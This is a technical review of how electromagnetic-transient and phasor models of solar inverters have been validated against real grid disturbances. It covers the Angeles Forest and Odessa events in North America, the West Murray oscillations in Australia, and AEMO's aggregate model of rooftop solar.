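Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory reconstructed part of the Angeles Forest disturbance of April 2018, one of those NERC reviewed. They needed an EMT model of the surrounding grid, but utilities generally have only phasor models. *Simulation and Postmortem Analysis* describes how they converted part of the western planning model to EMT. They chose which part by finding the minimum spanning tree, the set of lines with the lowest total impedance that connected the fault to the affected solar plants. They checked the result against waveforms from digital fault recorders.

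Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2023) planned a detailed model of the plant that included every inverter and its switching transistors. Debnath, Marthi and Choi (2025), in *Analysis of a Disturbance Event With Inverter-Based Resources Using EMT Simulations*, combined a detailed plant model with the grid model and replicated one affected plant's response. They then changed components in the plant and the grid to see which ones affected that response.

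This is better evidence than a comparison between two programs because the researchers started from a real disturbance. It also shows that EMT simulation can reproduce an event that planners' models missed. But the researchers knew the outcome in advance and studied one plant during one fault, so the result is weaker evidence that the model would predict the plant's response to another fault.

*Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review of models for large computing loads, proposes a stricter test: fix the model's structure, parameters, firmware and protection settings before the comparison, record the version, and test it on an event the modellers have not used. An error figure should be reported with the quantity it is a fraction of, such as the power before the disturbance, and the moment from which timing is measured. If the allowed timing error is only a few milliseconds,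 the recorder must capture the waveform. For the Angeles Forest plant, the Palmdale Roost disturbance three weeks later might have been a suitable second event, if the plant was exposed to it and its software had not changed.

Tests with hardware can cover faults that no plant has experienced. After the 2022 Odessa fault, a manufacturer changed how its inverters switch during faults, to keep their current within the overcurrent limit. NERC's *2022 Odessa Disturbance Webinar* reports that a hardware-in-the-loop test, which connects real control hardware to a simulated grid, confirmed that the change worked. Such tests include the controller's actual timing, but they still model the power stage and grid.

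There is also some informal evidence from wind power. In the ESIG webinar, a participant said that the EMT model of Quint's example turbine, whose power drops to zero after a fault, had matched the actual equipment. Quint did not dispute this.

### What compiled code does not settle

The Odessa overcurrent repair also shows how a real-code model can be wrong. According to NERC, someone has to visit the site to change the inverters' firmware and parameters, and the manufacturer does this only for owners who ask. Inverters of the same type may therefore run either the old or the new switching logic. If a plant still runs the old code, a library compiled from the new code would show it riding through a fault that could trip it. NERC noted that the EMT model would also need changing to match the repair. The interface has a field for the model's version, but someone must still compare it with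 the version installed at the plant.

The site settings, $p$ in the equations above, are separate from the code, so a library containing the inverter's own code would still have misrepresented Plant M if the simulation had low-voltage ride-through switched on.

Some protection may not be in the compiled code. Inverters often have a separate circuit next to each transistor that shuts the transistor off within microseconds if the current is too high. The main controller receives only a fault signal. If such circuits tripped the seven inverters at Plant U, a library made from the controller's code could not reproduce the trip without an additional model of the circuits.

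Protection included in the code can still fail to act if the simulated equipment around it is too simple. For example, a model that replaces the dc bus with an ideal source would never trigger the dc bus unbalance trip, even if it ran the exact code for that trip.

The inverter library does not include the plant controller either. *Control-Layer Interpretation of Reactive Power Recovery Limits in EMT-RMS Model Benchmarking* (2026) examines one anonymous 200 MW plant and shows why comparing numbers between models can mislead. A reactive power limit in an EMT model may represent what the converter can physically supply, while a similar number in the phasor model's plant controller may represent an operating rule. The two models could therefore appear to agree on the limit and still recover differently after a fault. The study does not address how common this is.

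Feeder relays are also separate equipment, so the inverter code would not have predicted the 2021 loss at Plant M, where relays disconnected every feeder. Relay makers can supply their own code through the same interface, or an engineer can model the relays from their settings.

Computing time limits how much of this detail planners can use. Simulating a plant with 79 inverters for 20 seconds, with a controller step of 100 microseconds, takes nearly 16 million calls to the control code, and the circuit needs even more calculations. Planners usually avoid this by combining the inverters into one, so their models can't show only some of a plant's inverters tripping, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory reports happened at most of the solar plants in the Angeles Forest disturbance.

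More efficient code can make simulations faster. Darii and colleagues cut the time needed to simulate five seconds of a block that generates transistor pulses from 12 seconds to 3, mainly by storing fewer values and skipping unnecessary calculations. *High-Performance Computing Based EMT Simulation of Large PV or Hybrid PV Plants* reports speed-ups of up to 58 times with more than 98% accuracy. That accuracy appears to measure how little the faster methods changed the simulation's results, not how closely those results match a real plant.

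Planners can also limit EMT simulation to one area and simulate the rest of the grid with phasors, as *EMT-TS Hybrid Simulation for Large Power Grids Considering IBR-Driven Dynamics* (2025) does with open-source programs. Remote plants like those that tripped in 2021 could still fall outside the EMT area.

### Open models and models inferred from data

Open models avoid the restrictions on inspection and sharing. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has published generic phasor models of inverter-based generators. According to iTeh Standards' *Generic RMS simulation models of inverter-based generators for power system dynamic analysis*, these models include protection and respond to unbalanced voltages, while the WECC library blocks do neither. For EMT simulation, EMTHub's *DLL Examples* includes an inverter control that EPRI wrote for the CIGRE and IEEE interface.

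Engineers can use open models to study a mechanism, teach it or check a simulation program, though Marthi, Debnath and Choi of Oak Ridge found few or no public benchmark models of solar plants for these purposes. An open model can't represent a particular plant without the manufacturer's information. Even when all the settings match, a generic controller may process its measurements differently from the plant's own controller.

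Other researchers try to infer the missing information. *Physics-Informed Learning of Proprietary Inverter Models for Grid Dynamic Studies* (2025) starts with the usual structure of an inverter's controls and adds neural network layers that learn how a proprietary inverter differs. In simplified form,

$\dfrac{dx}{dt} = F(x, v) + N_w(x, v)$

where $F$ represents the known controls, $v$ is the voltage, and $N_w$ is a correction whose weights $w$ the researchers fit to data. *Systematic Gray-Box Identification Methodology for Voltage Source Converters* (2026) derives a model with physically meaningful parameters from a closed EMT model, for cases where the manufacturer provides no description of the converter's response at different frequencies.

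Inference is most justified when a manufacturer refuses to help or has left the business. Researchers can also subject a closed model to many more disturbances than a real plant will experience. However, any omission in the closed model carries over, so if it has no phase-jump trip, the inferred model will lack one too. A model inferred from a plant's recordings has the same gaps as playback. Both limits support Quint's objection to fitting models to data, although his alternative requires manufacturers to provide the information.

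Inferring an inverter's behavior from measurements is better suited to small disturbances. An engineer can inject small voltage or current signals at selected frequencies and measure the inverter's response without knowing its code. *Scalable Impedance Identification of Diverse IBRs via Cluster-Specialized Neural Networks* (2026) uses neural networks to extend such measurements to different operating points and types of inverter. Its data came from analytical models of six inverters, so its results don't establish how well the method works on commercial equipment. Even accurate results would describe only the inverter's response to small changes, not its trip thresholds.

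## The West Murray oscillations and Australia's rules for accepting generator models

Australia's system operator, AEMO, has more power to demand detailed models than planners in most of North America, and in 2019 it built an EMT model of the grid across two states. That model exposed a dangerous interaction between five solar farms in the West Murray Zone, a remote area of north-west Victoria and south-west New South Wales. A year later, a different oscillation appeared in the same area. AEMO first learned of it from measurements, and its cause took almost five years to establish.

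### What owners must supply

A developer who wants to connect a plant to Australia's eastern grid first negotiates its performance standards. For each requirement, such as ride-through or voltage control, the National Electricity Rules set a minimum level and a stricter level that guarantees acceptance. The developer can agree with the network company and AEMO on a value between the two, and the plant must then meet it.

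AEMO needs models to judge whether a plant will meet these standards. The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the rules, used its *Generating System Model Guidelines* to expand the data that owners must provide and to require AEMO to publish the details. Owners supply a phasor model for PSS/E and an EMT model for PSCAD. The disturbances defined in AEMO's *Power System Model Guidelines* (2018) include voltage angle jumps and clouds passing over a solar farm.

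AEMO has a broader right to see inside models than the grid operator in Texas. Its *Guideline for Preparation of a Releasable User Guide* defines a model as a functional block diagram together with its source code. When manufacturers objected, AEMO replied in its *PSMG Draft Determination and Report* that only AEMO was entitled to source code and that other companies would get closed versions. In practice, the EMT models AEMO uses are often closed too. Two AEMO engineers and a colleague from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) wrote in *Identifying Potential Sub-Synchronous Oscillations Using Impedance Scan Approach* (Shah, Lu and Modi, 2024) that confidentiality can make it hard for operators to obtain control diagrams and parameters.

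Before accepting a model, AEMO requires a series of simulations called Dynamic Model Acceptance Tests. These cover weak grids and sudden changes in sunlight or wind, according to AEMO's *Dynamic Model Acceptance Test Guideline*. AEMO also asks for evidence from laboratory tests that the equipment can ride through several faults in a row. Like ERCOT's quality tests, the simulations do not establish that a plant will meet its performance standards, according to gridmo's *Template* (2024), documentation for a commercial testing program.

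Before connection, an owner's data come from designs and factory tests. After commissioning, the owner tests the finished plant, compares the measurements with the model and corrects the registered data. AEMO's *Power System Model Guidelines* (2023) cover how to measure accuracy and what happens when a model is not accurate enough. Owners must get approval before changing any setting that affects performance. However, tests at a single plant would be unlikely to reveal a problem like the one in West Murray, which occurred only when several plants were running at once.

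### How plants oscillate together on a weak grid

A grid is weak at a point if a small change in current there causes a large change in voltage. West Murray is weak because long lines separate it from the synchronous generators that hold voltage steady. It is also sunny, so developers built many solar farms close together there.

On such a grid, an inverter's response to a voltage change noticeably changes the voltage again, and the inverter then responds to that new change. If the response comes late enough in the cycle, it can reinforce the original movement. Neighbouring inverters measure the same voltage and respond too.

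The feedback equation used earlier to explain the blind spot in playback can be extended to cover this. Suppose that $n$ identical inverters share a connection point, each changes its current by $y\,\Delta V$ when the voltage changes by $\Delta V$, and the grid has impedance $Z$. Then

$\Delta V = \dfrac{\Delta V_g}{1 - nZy}$

where $\Delta V_g$ is the change that would occur if the inverters did not respond. Doubling the number of inverters has the same effect as doubling the grid's impedance. If $nZy$ is 0.6 at some frequency, the inverters magnify a disturbance there 2.5 times, but it dies away. If $nZy$ is 1.2, the oscillation grows until something, such as a current limit, stops it. Switching off half the inverters would bring 1.2 back to 0.6.

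Checking each plant on its own can miss this. Three identical plants at a shared connection point, each with a short-circuit ratio of 6, together behave like one plant with a ratio of 2. Reducing the inverters' power may not help, because an inverter producing no active power still responds to the voltage through its PLL and voltage controls.

### The limits of September 2019

On 13 September 2019, AEMO halved the permitted output of the Broken Hill solar farm in New South Wales and the Gannawarra, Karadoc, Wemen and Bannerton solar farms in Victoria. The five had a combined capacity of 350 MW, according to PV Tech's *Constraints on Australian solar farms lifted following ‘mammoth’ industry effort*. RenewEconomy's *AEMO slashes output of five big solar farms by half* reported that Broken Hill's limit fell from 52 to 26 MW and Gannawarra's from 50 to 25 MW.

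AEMO's new EMT model of the Victorian and New South Wales networks had prompted the decision. It indicated that a fault on a single line, with all other equipment in service, would leave the five farms oscillating indefinitely. AEMO explained in *Power System Limitations in North Western Victoria* (2019) that the farms made one another's responses worse. In the simulations, switching off inverters was effective but cutting the farms' power alone was not, so AEMO also allowed only half of the inverters to stay online. *Power system operation with high share of inverter-based resources*, a presentation by AEMO engineer Badrzadeh, reports that even cutting output to zero would have had a negligible effect with every inverter running.

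On 30 November and 1 December, AEMO and the network companies switched lines on the real grid to test the prediction. The oscillations appeared, and Badrzadeh reports that the simulation matched the measurements well when a line opened and then reclosed. This is strong evidence for the model because the engineers made their prediction before the test. The prediction was probably slightly optimistic, though, since AEMO concluded from the tests that it might have to disconnect more than half of the inverters.

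AEMO's documents are inconsistent about whether simulations showed the oscillations before they appeared on the grid. AEMO's *West Murray Zone Power System Oscillations 2020-2021* (2023) says that oscillations of 7 to 12 Hz appeared in simulations in 2019 and that tests later that year confirmed they were real. But AEMO's *Analysis of Sub-synchronous Oscillations in West Murray Zone Power System in Australia* (2025) describes an 8 Hz incident in 2018 that began when a 220 kV line disconnected. pv magazine's *Jolted AEMO radically curtails output of five large solar farms* (2019) also reported that voltage fluctuations had apparently caused concern for at least two weeks before the limits. The 2019 document, written closest to the events, says that simulation identified the need for limits. Most likely, simulation established the danger and its cause, possibly after someone had noticed signs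 of trouble on the grid.

Either way, the prediction came too late for the original connection decisions, because the farms had already been operating for some time. RenewEconomy's *New modelling exposed grid problems that forced solar farms to cut output* reported that the limits surprised the industry. According to Badrzadeh, the original control settings were based on a stronger grid than the inverters actually had, and the instability arose partly from interactions between farms. The earlier studies had missed both problems. Only a model that included all the farms could fully show the interactions, and AEMO did not have one until 2019.

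### The retuned inverters

All five farms used inverters from the German company SMA. AEMO and the network companies worked with SMA and the farms on new control settings, and tried them in simulation first. In the third week of April 2020, the farms switched to the new settings and engineers repeated the tests on the grid. The oscillations were now damped. On 24 April, AEMO provisionally removed the limits, as it announced in *Constraints lifted for West Murray solar farms* (2020).

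The EMT model was right about the oscillations and the effects of removing inverters and applying the new settings. It succeeded where the models of the Odessa plants failed, probably because the oscillations depended on control loops that the manufacturer's model contained, rather than on a protective function missing from the model, and because AEMO simulated the plants together.

Badrzadeh concluded that the match gave confidence in using EMT models for any what-if scenario involving these oscillations. That claim is reasonable for the 8 Hz oscillations, but it did not cover other frequencies or operating conditions, and the next problem involved both.

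### The oscillations that measurements revealed

At 12:35 on 20 August 2020, nine months before the first Odessa fault, a wrong relay setting disconnected a healthy 220 kV line between Ararat and Crowlands. A control scheme then disconnected 184 MW of wind generation, as designed. Wemen solar farm unexpectedly tripped as well, removing another 63 MW. The farm's owner later disabled its vector shift (phase-jump) protection and its anti-islanding scheme.

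Seconds after the line opened, the voltage began to oscillate at about 19 Hz, and it continued for around 30 seconds. Engineers then found similar oscillations in data from quiet periods, when there was no disturbance. AEMO's 2023 report gives the following readings from the 220 kV substation at Red Cliffs. The size is the largest peak-to-trough swing in voltage, as a share of normal voltage.

| Date | Frequency (Hz) | Size | Duration | Conditions |
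|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2020 | 19 | 0.65% | 30 seconds | Line trip without a fault |
| 25 May 2021 | 16.5 | 2.2% | 12 minutes | Line to New South Wales out of service |
| 29 July 2021 | 18 | 0.9% | 85 seconds | Murraylink, a dc link to South Australia, disconnected |
| 11 August 2021 | 16.5 | 0.85% | 45 minutes | Switching near Wemen, after dark |
| 16 November 2021 | 18 | 1.94% | 37 minutes | A transformer at Wemen out of service |
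| 28 December 2021 | 20 | 1.95% | 137 seconds | Wemen solar farm producing no power |

These frequencies describe how fast the voltage's magnitude rises and falls. The waveform contains components at 50 Hz plus and minus the oscillation frequency, so a 19 Hz oscillation appears at 31 and 69 Hz. Such an oscillation is too fast for ordinary phasor simulation.

The swings were much larger near the solar farms. On 16 November 2021, the voltage varied by about 17% at Bannerton's connection point and 9% at Wemen's, according to AEMO's *West Murray Zone Power System Oscillations on 16 November 2021* (2023). These are the largest variations over the whole episode, so they may include slower changes. Of Wemen's 39 inverters, 35 tripped. The owner examined two of them and found that the peak voltage had exceeded their protection settings, which a working inverter should detect. The oscillation continued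 for about half an hour after the inverters tripped.

AEMO tried to find the source by elimination. The oscillations continued when engineers put a voltage-regulating device at Horsham on manual control and when Murraylink was disconnected. They stayed in north-west Victoria when the line to New South Wales was out of service. Changes in local demand coincided with only some episodes. Wemen did not seem to be the sole cause, because it was disconnected, partly tripped or producing no power in three of the five cases that AEMO studied in detail.

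The recordings were not enough to settle the question. Many solar farms had recorders without synchronised clocks, so nobody could tell which farm had started to oscillate first. Owners had no recordings of their PLLs' output or of several other internal signals. In its *PMU Cost Benefit Analysis for NSW region* (2022), AEMO described itself as "flying blind" because its control room could not see such oscillations as they happened. A month after publishing the 2023 report, AEMO found from additional events that the start of the oscillations had some correlation with changes in sunlight, as it reported in *West Murray Zone power system oscillations* (2023).

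### Finding the cause in closed models

AEMO and NREL then measured how the solar farms' closed EMT models responded to small test signals at each frequency. Their software inserts the signals between a simulated plant and the grid and records the voltage and current on both sides, which gives the plant's impedance $Z_i$ and the grid's impedance $Z_g$. The ratio

$L(s) = \dfrac{Z_g(s)}{Z_i(s)}$

plays the role of $ZY$ in the earlier equation, with the opposite sign for the plant's current, so the danger lies near −1 instead of 1. If the curve of $L$ encircles −1 clockwise as the frequency rises, connecting the plant makes the system unstable, provided that the plant and the grid are each stable on their own.

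The team scanned the three farms near the largest swings, which AEMO's 2025 report calls SF1, SF2 and SF3. When connected alone to an ideal grid, each farm had a poorly damped resonance near 17 Hz if sunlight was too weak for it to reach its power target. Each became unstable if the short-circuit ratio was 2.5 or less. But the actual ratios in West Murray, calculated in the usual way, were well above 2.5, so a single farm on a weak grid could not explain the oscillations.

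The explanation came from scanning SF3 inside the model of the whole area. With SF1 and SF2 in strong sunlight and SF3 in weak sunlight, a 17 Hz oscillation died away. With all three in weak sunlight, SF1 and SF2 gave the surrounding grid a damped resonance at 23 Hz. Connecting SF3 moved this resonance to 17 Hz and made its damping negative. A full EMT simulation then produced sustained 17 Hz oscillations when the sunlight on SF3 dropped.

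The oscillations required SF3. Even with SF1 and SF2 offline, SF3 caused 17 Hz oscillations, though these slowly died out. SF1 and SF2 made the oscillations better or worse depending on how much sunlight they were receiving. The report is less clear about SF2's role. According to the text, SF3 and SF2 together produce negative damping, but the summary table rates the risk of that combination as only medium. This inconsistency does not affect the conclusion about SF3.

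SF3's owner, the network company, AEMO and the inverter manufacturer changed the farm's controls. A new scan no longer showed the 17 Hz resonance, and in July 2025 AEMO reported that the controls were performing as expected. The successful repair is stronger evidence for the diagnosis than the match between simulations, because all the simulations used the same closed models.

The manufacturers' models could reproduce the oscillation, but only when several farms were in weak sunlight at the same time. Earlier studies had probably missed this combination. AEMO's published account of its 2019 studies concerns oscillations after a line fault. Engineers also often use the short-circuit ratio to choose which plants need detailed study. That ratio describes the grid at 50 Hz, but the farms had changed the impedance at other frequencies. No library or parameter check would have caught the problem,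 and neither would a test on a single plant.

Shah and colleagues warn that engineers who adjust an EMT model until it reproduces an incident can identify the wrong source. Tuning a model to a recording can similarly hide the model's errors. An ordinary simulation also gives little indication of how close a stable system is to instability.

### Delays, computing time and complaints

The 2019 limits lasted seven months. RenewEconomy reported from AEMO's figures that renewable curtailment on the eastern grid reached a record 6% of output in the last quarter of 2019, and that the limits were among the main contributors. AEMO also postponed final approval of new plants in the area, because it could not assess them while the behaviour of the existing ones was about to change. About 1,200 MW of projects had been committed and another 3,000 MW were in the application phase. The oscillations did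 not cause all of that delay, since AEMO put the thermal limit of the area's lines at 1,700 MW.

Network upgrades took even longer. In December 2019, AEMO declared that Red Cliffs needed another 312 MVA of fault level, a measure of grid strength, and aimed to obtain it by January 2021. Synchronous condensers, rotating machines that support voltage without generating power, can provide this fault level. Some of the farms operating at the time had not had to offset their effect on grid strength when they connected.

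Manufacturers and developers had complained about the rules before the West Murray oscillations began. SMA (2017) argued that proposed changes to the technical requirements might make an already difficult connection process harder. During consultation on the model guidelines, three submissions argued that AEMO did not need both phasor and EMT models of certain plants because the two were identical. AEMO replied that it used both daily and that phasor models alone could not represent some phenomena. The oscillations showed that AEMO was right about the limits of phasor models. SMA's concern about delay was also fair, though in 2019 the instability, and not only the paperwork, caused the delays.

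Computing time is a harder problem to solve. Shah and colleagues report that one scan of a single farm took two to four hours, and one scan within the model of the whole area took two to four days. Each scan covers one operating condition. If three farms can each be offline, in weak sunlight or in strong sunlight, there are 27 combinations, and scanning them one after another in the whole-area model would take 54 to 108 days. Varying reactive power or taking lines out of service would require more scans. Once engineers have a farm's impedance, however, they can test it against a new grid strength in seconds.

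AEMO has tried to spread and reduce these costs. Its Connections Simulation Tool gives applicants cloud computing and PSCAD licences to test their models before they apply (AEMO, 2023). AEMO wrote in the same report that industry needed better access to grid models to reduce the time and cost of approval. *AEMO Operations Simulator* (Ramamurthy, 2024) describes work to identify the slowest plant models and speed up the EMT model of the mainland grid, with the eventual aim of running it for the control room.

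### The changes since 2025

AEMO now considers it feasible to scan plants for these oscillations during connection, so that owners can adjust controls before a problem reaches the grid. In its 2025 report, it described a continuing programme to explore scanning for connection, planning and operation, but this is not a mandatory test. In its earlier incident report, it recommended giving operators a defined limit for acceptable oscillations and more high-speed recorders. It also raised the possibility of requiring plants to detect instability, estimate their own contribution and disconnect if that contribution was large.

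New access standards became mandatory for projects that had not received a response to their connection enquiry by 21 August 2025, according to gridmo's *Template*. Projects that had a response but no offer to connect could choose to adopt some or all of them. A developer who enquired in 2026 therefore has to meet the new standards, but the West Murray farms connected under older ones. The original remedy was still in use at one of those farms, Bannerton, on 1 September 2024. AEMO was capping its output at 45 MW, against the farm's own forecast of 63 MW, to manage voltage oscillations that could follow a disturbance, according to WattClarity's *Which Solar Farm DUIDs were curtailed at 12:35*.

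## Rooftop solar in Australia, aggregate models and measured disconnection

Households with solar panels do not have to give AEMO detailed models before they connect, as the West Murray solar farms did, although together they can supply far more power than those farms. At 2:12 p.m. on 25 March 2024, small solar systems, most of them on rooftops, were producing 1,478 MW in South Australia, or 79% of the power the state was using. When a fault lowers the voltage across a city, the inverters in many of these systems can switch off within a few hundredths of a second.

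### One model for thousands of roofs

Planners' models of the transmission grid stop at the substations that feed local networks, and nobody holds a tested model of every inverter product on the roofs. Planners therefore cannot simulate each household inverter, so they attach one aggregate model to each substation. This model represents thousands of different inverters at different voltages, so it can trip in part, and the share that trips grows gradually with the depth of the voltage dip. By contrast, the single equivalent inverter that stood for a whole plant at Odessa had to trip or ride through as a unit.

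AEMO used to treat rooftop solar as negative demand, in a load model that it had last tuned in 1999. Neither the demand nor the solar in that model could trip. AEMO's *PSS®E models for load and distributed PV in the NEM* (2022) describes the replacement model for Australia's eastern grid, which builds on DER_A, an aggregate model of small solar and battery systems that a group led by WECC released in 2018. NERC's *DER_A Model Parameterization* (2019) helps American planners choose DER_A's parameters, and the standards that followed FERC's Order 901 cover who must supply the data.

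DER_A could not reproduce some trips that AEMO knew about, so AEMO added 13 stages of tripping on low frequency, 13 on high frequency and three on how fast frequency changes. AEMO's version has 134 parameters, which it sets for each region according to the age of the inverters there, because Australia's inverter standard, AS/NZS 4777, has changed twice. AEMO assumes that inverters installed before 9 October 2016 follow the 2005 edition, those installed from then until the end of 2021 follow the 2015 edition, and newer ones follow the 2020 edition.

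The model also needs the solar capacity below each substation. AEMO matched about 86% of the capacity to a location and scaled up the capacity at those locations to cover the rest. It based the trip settings on laboratory tests, recordings from homes and a survey of manufacturers.

### From a voltage dip to lost megawatts

The model calculates the loss from the lowest voltage during the fault, $V_{min}$. Inverters begin to stop injecting current at an upper threshold $V_{hi}$, which AEMO set at 0.9 pu, and all of them have stopped at a lower threshold $V_{lo}$. Between the two, the share that stops is

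$A = \dfrac{V_{hi} - V_{min}}{V_{hi} - V_{lo}}$

and below $V_{lo}$ it is 1. When the voltage returns, a fraction $r$ of the stopped inverters resumes. The share of output that stays off is therefore

$F = (1 - r)A$

The inverters that resume output have gone through momentary cessation, and the others have tripped. The model trips inverters only if the voltage stays below 0.9 pu for longer than 27 milliseconds (2005 edition) or 37 milliseconds (2015 edition). If the voltage stays below $V_{lo}$ for more than about 1.6 to 1.8 seconds, the model trips the entire output.

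Suppose the inverters below one substation are producing 500 MW, with 200 MW from 2005-edition inverters and 300 MW from 2015-edition ones. A fault lowers the voltage to 0.6 pu for 100 milliseconds. That is below the older group's lower threshold, and AEMO's recovery fraction for the group is 0.625, so 37.5% of its 200 MW, or 75 MW, stays off.

For the newer group, $r$ is 0.713. In AEMO's example of a dip to 0.6 pu, 78% of these inverters stay connected, which implies a $V_{lo}$ of about 0.51 pu. Then $A$ is 0.3/0.39, or 0.77, and $F$ is 0.287 × 0.77, or 22%. Another 66 MW stays off, for a total of 141 MW, or 28% of the output. In a dip to 0.8 pu, the newer group would lose about 7%. AEMO's model averages the parameters of the two groups before it applies the formula, so its result would differ slightly.

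The starting voltage can distort the result. If a substation was at 1.05 pu before a fault and its voltage rose by 0.10 pu, the model's overvoltage part would trip 40% of the solar output. Voltages in planning snapshots are often unrealistic, and AEMO considered this loss too high. Its version therefore treats the voltage before the fault as 1.0 pu and measures each change from there.

The phasor model cannot represent trips caused by phase jumps. AEMO has built an EMT version with four stages of phase-jump tripping. Manitoba Hydro International's *Composite Load and Distributed PV Model Validation in PSCAD™/EMTDC™* compares the EMT models with the phasor results and with high-speed recordings of past disturbances.

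### Counting the inverters that switched off

To measure how household inverters behave, AEMO worked with the University of New South Wales (UNSW) and Solar Analytics, a company that monitors home solar systems. AEMO's *Behaviour of distributed resources during power system disturbances* (2021) covers 15 voltage disturbances between 2017 and 2020, with samples of 224 to 4,179 systems in the affected region. The monitors took a reading every 5 or 60 seconds. AEMO counted a system as disconnected if its output fell by more than 95% for at least one reading in the few minutes after the disturbance.

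Slow readings are less of a problem here than at Blue Cut because household inverters wait at least a minute before they reconnect, so most trips should appear in the data. A half-second pause would not appear, so momentary cessation in homes remains largely unmeasured.

The highest share of sampled systems disconnected on 3 March 2017, after a series of faults at the Torrens Island switchyard, about 12 km from Adelaide's suburbs. About 41% of the sampled systems in South Australia disconnected (95% confidence interval 35% to 47%). On 26 November 2019, equipment exploded at a substation in south-east Queensland, and 16% of the state's sampled systems disconnected (14% to 17%). Within 50 km of that fault, about 25% disconnected.

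More systems disconnected in disturbances with deeper voltage dips. A linear fit explains 71% of the variation within 50 km of the fault and 72% between 50 and 150 km, but only 33% between 150 and 250 km. The voltages come from recorders on the transmission network near each fault, because the monitoring data give only a home's postcode, not the voltage its inverter measured during the dip.

The sample size sets the width of the confidence intervals. For a share $p$ in a sample of $n$ systems, the interval extends on each side by roughly

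$1.96\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}}$

If 20% of systems disconnect, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points for a sample of 224 systems and 1 point for 4,179. The formula assumes a random sample, but Solar Analytics customers were not randomly selected. Some manufacturers were over-represented, so AEMO calculated a rate for each manufacturer with more than 30 inverters in the sample and weighted it by that manufacturer's installed capacity. This raised some estimates and lowered others. The weighting cannot correct for other differences. For example, owners who pay attention to their systems may also have better installers.

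Recordings from local feeders in Queensland give an independent check, although they show only the total of demand and solar. Household appliances also trip in a voltage dip, so AEMO estimated the lost demand from periods with little sun and attributed the rest of the change to solar. On one residential feeder, about 7% of the solar disconnected in a dip to 0.85 pu and about 12% in a dip to 0.75 pu. AEMO did not know exactly how much solar was running on the feeder, and few of the faults were severe.

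UNSW's *Project MATCH Knowledge Sharing Report 2* (2024) states that the industry is adopting the analysis methods developed in a later project using the same monitoring data.

### Inverters in the laboratory

Between 2018 and 2021, UNSW tested 27 popular inverters from 11 manufacturers. The inverters represented about 20% of Australia's installed small solar capacity. Engineers connected each one to a controlled voltage source and applied voltage dips and rises, phase jumps and frequency changes. They set 20 inverters to the 2015 edition of the inverter standard and nine to the 2005 edition, testing two under both.

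Eight of the 20 newer inverters and four of the nine older ones rode through all 27 voltage dips, which lasted 80 to 220 milliseconds. The others tripped or cut their power during at least one. The 2015 edition of the standard did not include a test for such short dips, so an inverter could pass its compliance tests and still trip or cut its power during one.

The table shows the results of testing the 20 newer inverters with 120-millisecond dips. The last two columns show the results of the formula above, first with the parameters that AEMO initially derived from these tests and then with its final values.

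| Lowest voltage (pu) | Tripped in the laboratory | First model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 6% | 7% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 12% | 15% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 18% | 22% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 29% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 29% | 29% |

The laboratory percentages count products, so a curve based on them gives a rarely sold inverter as much weight as a popular one. In a separate test with a 100-millisecond voltage dip to 0.22 pu, five of the nine older products disconnected, but those five accounted for only 95 MW of the 560 MW that all nine represented. Three of the 20 newer products disconnected in the same test, and they accounted for 157 MW of 770 MW.

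Individual inverters also behaved in ways that a smooth curve cannot show. One tripped on overcurrent in a dip to 0.4 pu but rode through a deeper dip to 0.3 pu. Some recorded a low-frequency trip although the engineers had disturbed only the voltage waveform, much like the inverters at Blue Cut.

When the voltage angle jumped by 30 degrees, 12 of the 20 newer inverters tripped or cut their power, compared with one of the nine older ones. The voltage curves in AEMO's phasor model instead give the newer group the smaller loss.

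In other tests, the inverters mostly behaved as the standard requires. The 2015 edition requires an inverter to disconnect within 0.2 seconds when the voltage rises too high. Seventeen of the 20 disconnected, although the slowest took about a second. All 20 waited at least a minute before reconnecting, and 19 then increased their power gradually as required. AEMO did not treat the other inverter's behaviour as a breach, because UNSW's test conditions differed from those of the official compliance test.

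### The model before and after refitting

When AEMO simulated past disturbances with its first set of parameters, the model lost less solar output than the field data showed. AEMO left the recovery fractions unchanged and raised the lower threshold until the simulated losses came closer to the measurements. For the 2015 group, the threshold rose from about 0.42 to 0.51 pu, which increased the predicted loss from 18% to 22% for a voltage dip to 0.6 pu.

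AEMO suggested that the tested inverters might not represent the whole fleet. The way it drew the curve may also have contributed, because it set the loss to zero at 0.9 pu, even though three of the 20 newer inverters had tripped at that voltage. The feeder data partly support this choice, since they show smaller losses in shallow dips than the laboratory counts do.

After the refit, the largest errors in solar loss across the voltage disturbances were an underestimate of 25% and an overestimate of 33%. AEMO had tuned the parameters on those same disturbances, so the errors show how well one set of values fits many past events but are weaker evidence of how well it would predict a new one. AEMO's *PSS®E composite load and distributed PV model updates* (2024) describes further improvements.

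AEMO's *Validation of dynamic models for distributed PV and composite load* (2025) compares measurements from three severe faults in early 2024 with a simulation that combines the solar model and a new model of customer demand. The table gives the results for two of the faults, with the uncertainty of the estimates in brackets.

| Fault | Quantity | Measured (MW) | Simulated (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
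| Victoria, 13 February 2024 | Solar lost | 424 (347–508) | 419 |
| | Customer demand lost | 1,294 (1,111–1,577) | 909 |
| | Change in demand on the grid | −870 | −490 |
| South Australia, 25 March 2024 | Solar lost | 222 (192–266) | 223 |
| | Customer demand lost | 104 (59–158) | 200 |
| | Change in demand on the grid | +118 | +23 |

The simulated and measured solar losses agree almost perfectly. However, the test was not blind, because AEMO adjusted the simulated faults until the voltages matched the recordings. The Victorian event consisted of four faults in a few seconds, and the model can calculate a loss only for the first fault that crosses its thresholds. AEMO therefore simulated the third fault, the deepest, and compared the result with the loss from all four. The close agreement is probably partly luck, especially as the measured losses are uncertain by roughly 20%.

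The demand model was much less accurate. In South Australia, it simulated almost twice the loss of demand that actually occurred, so it missed most of the rise in demand on the grid. At a substation in the Melbourne suburb of Ringwood, the old load model gave roughly the right power after the fault because two errors cancelled out. It omitted both the solar trips and a similar amount of lost demand. Adding only the new solar model made the result worse.

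### New standards and wrong settings

The test results led AEMO and others to revise the standard. The 2020 edition includes tests for short voltage dips and phase jumps, and specifies more precisely how inverters must measure the grid. *GPST Topic 9*, published by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, reports that every tested single-phase inverter set to this edition rode through voltage disturbances as required, and through phase jumps of up to 60 degrees without a significant loss of output.

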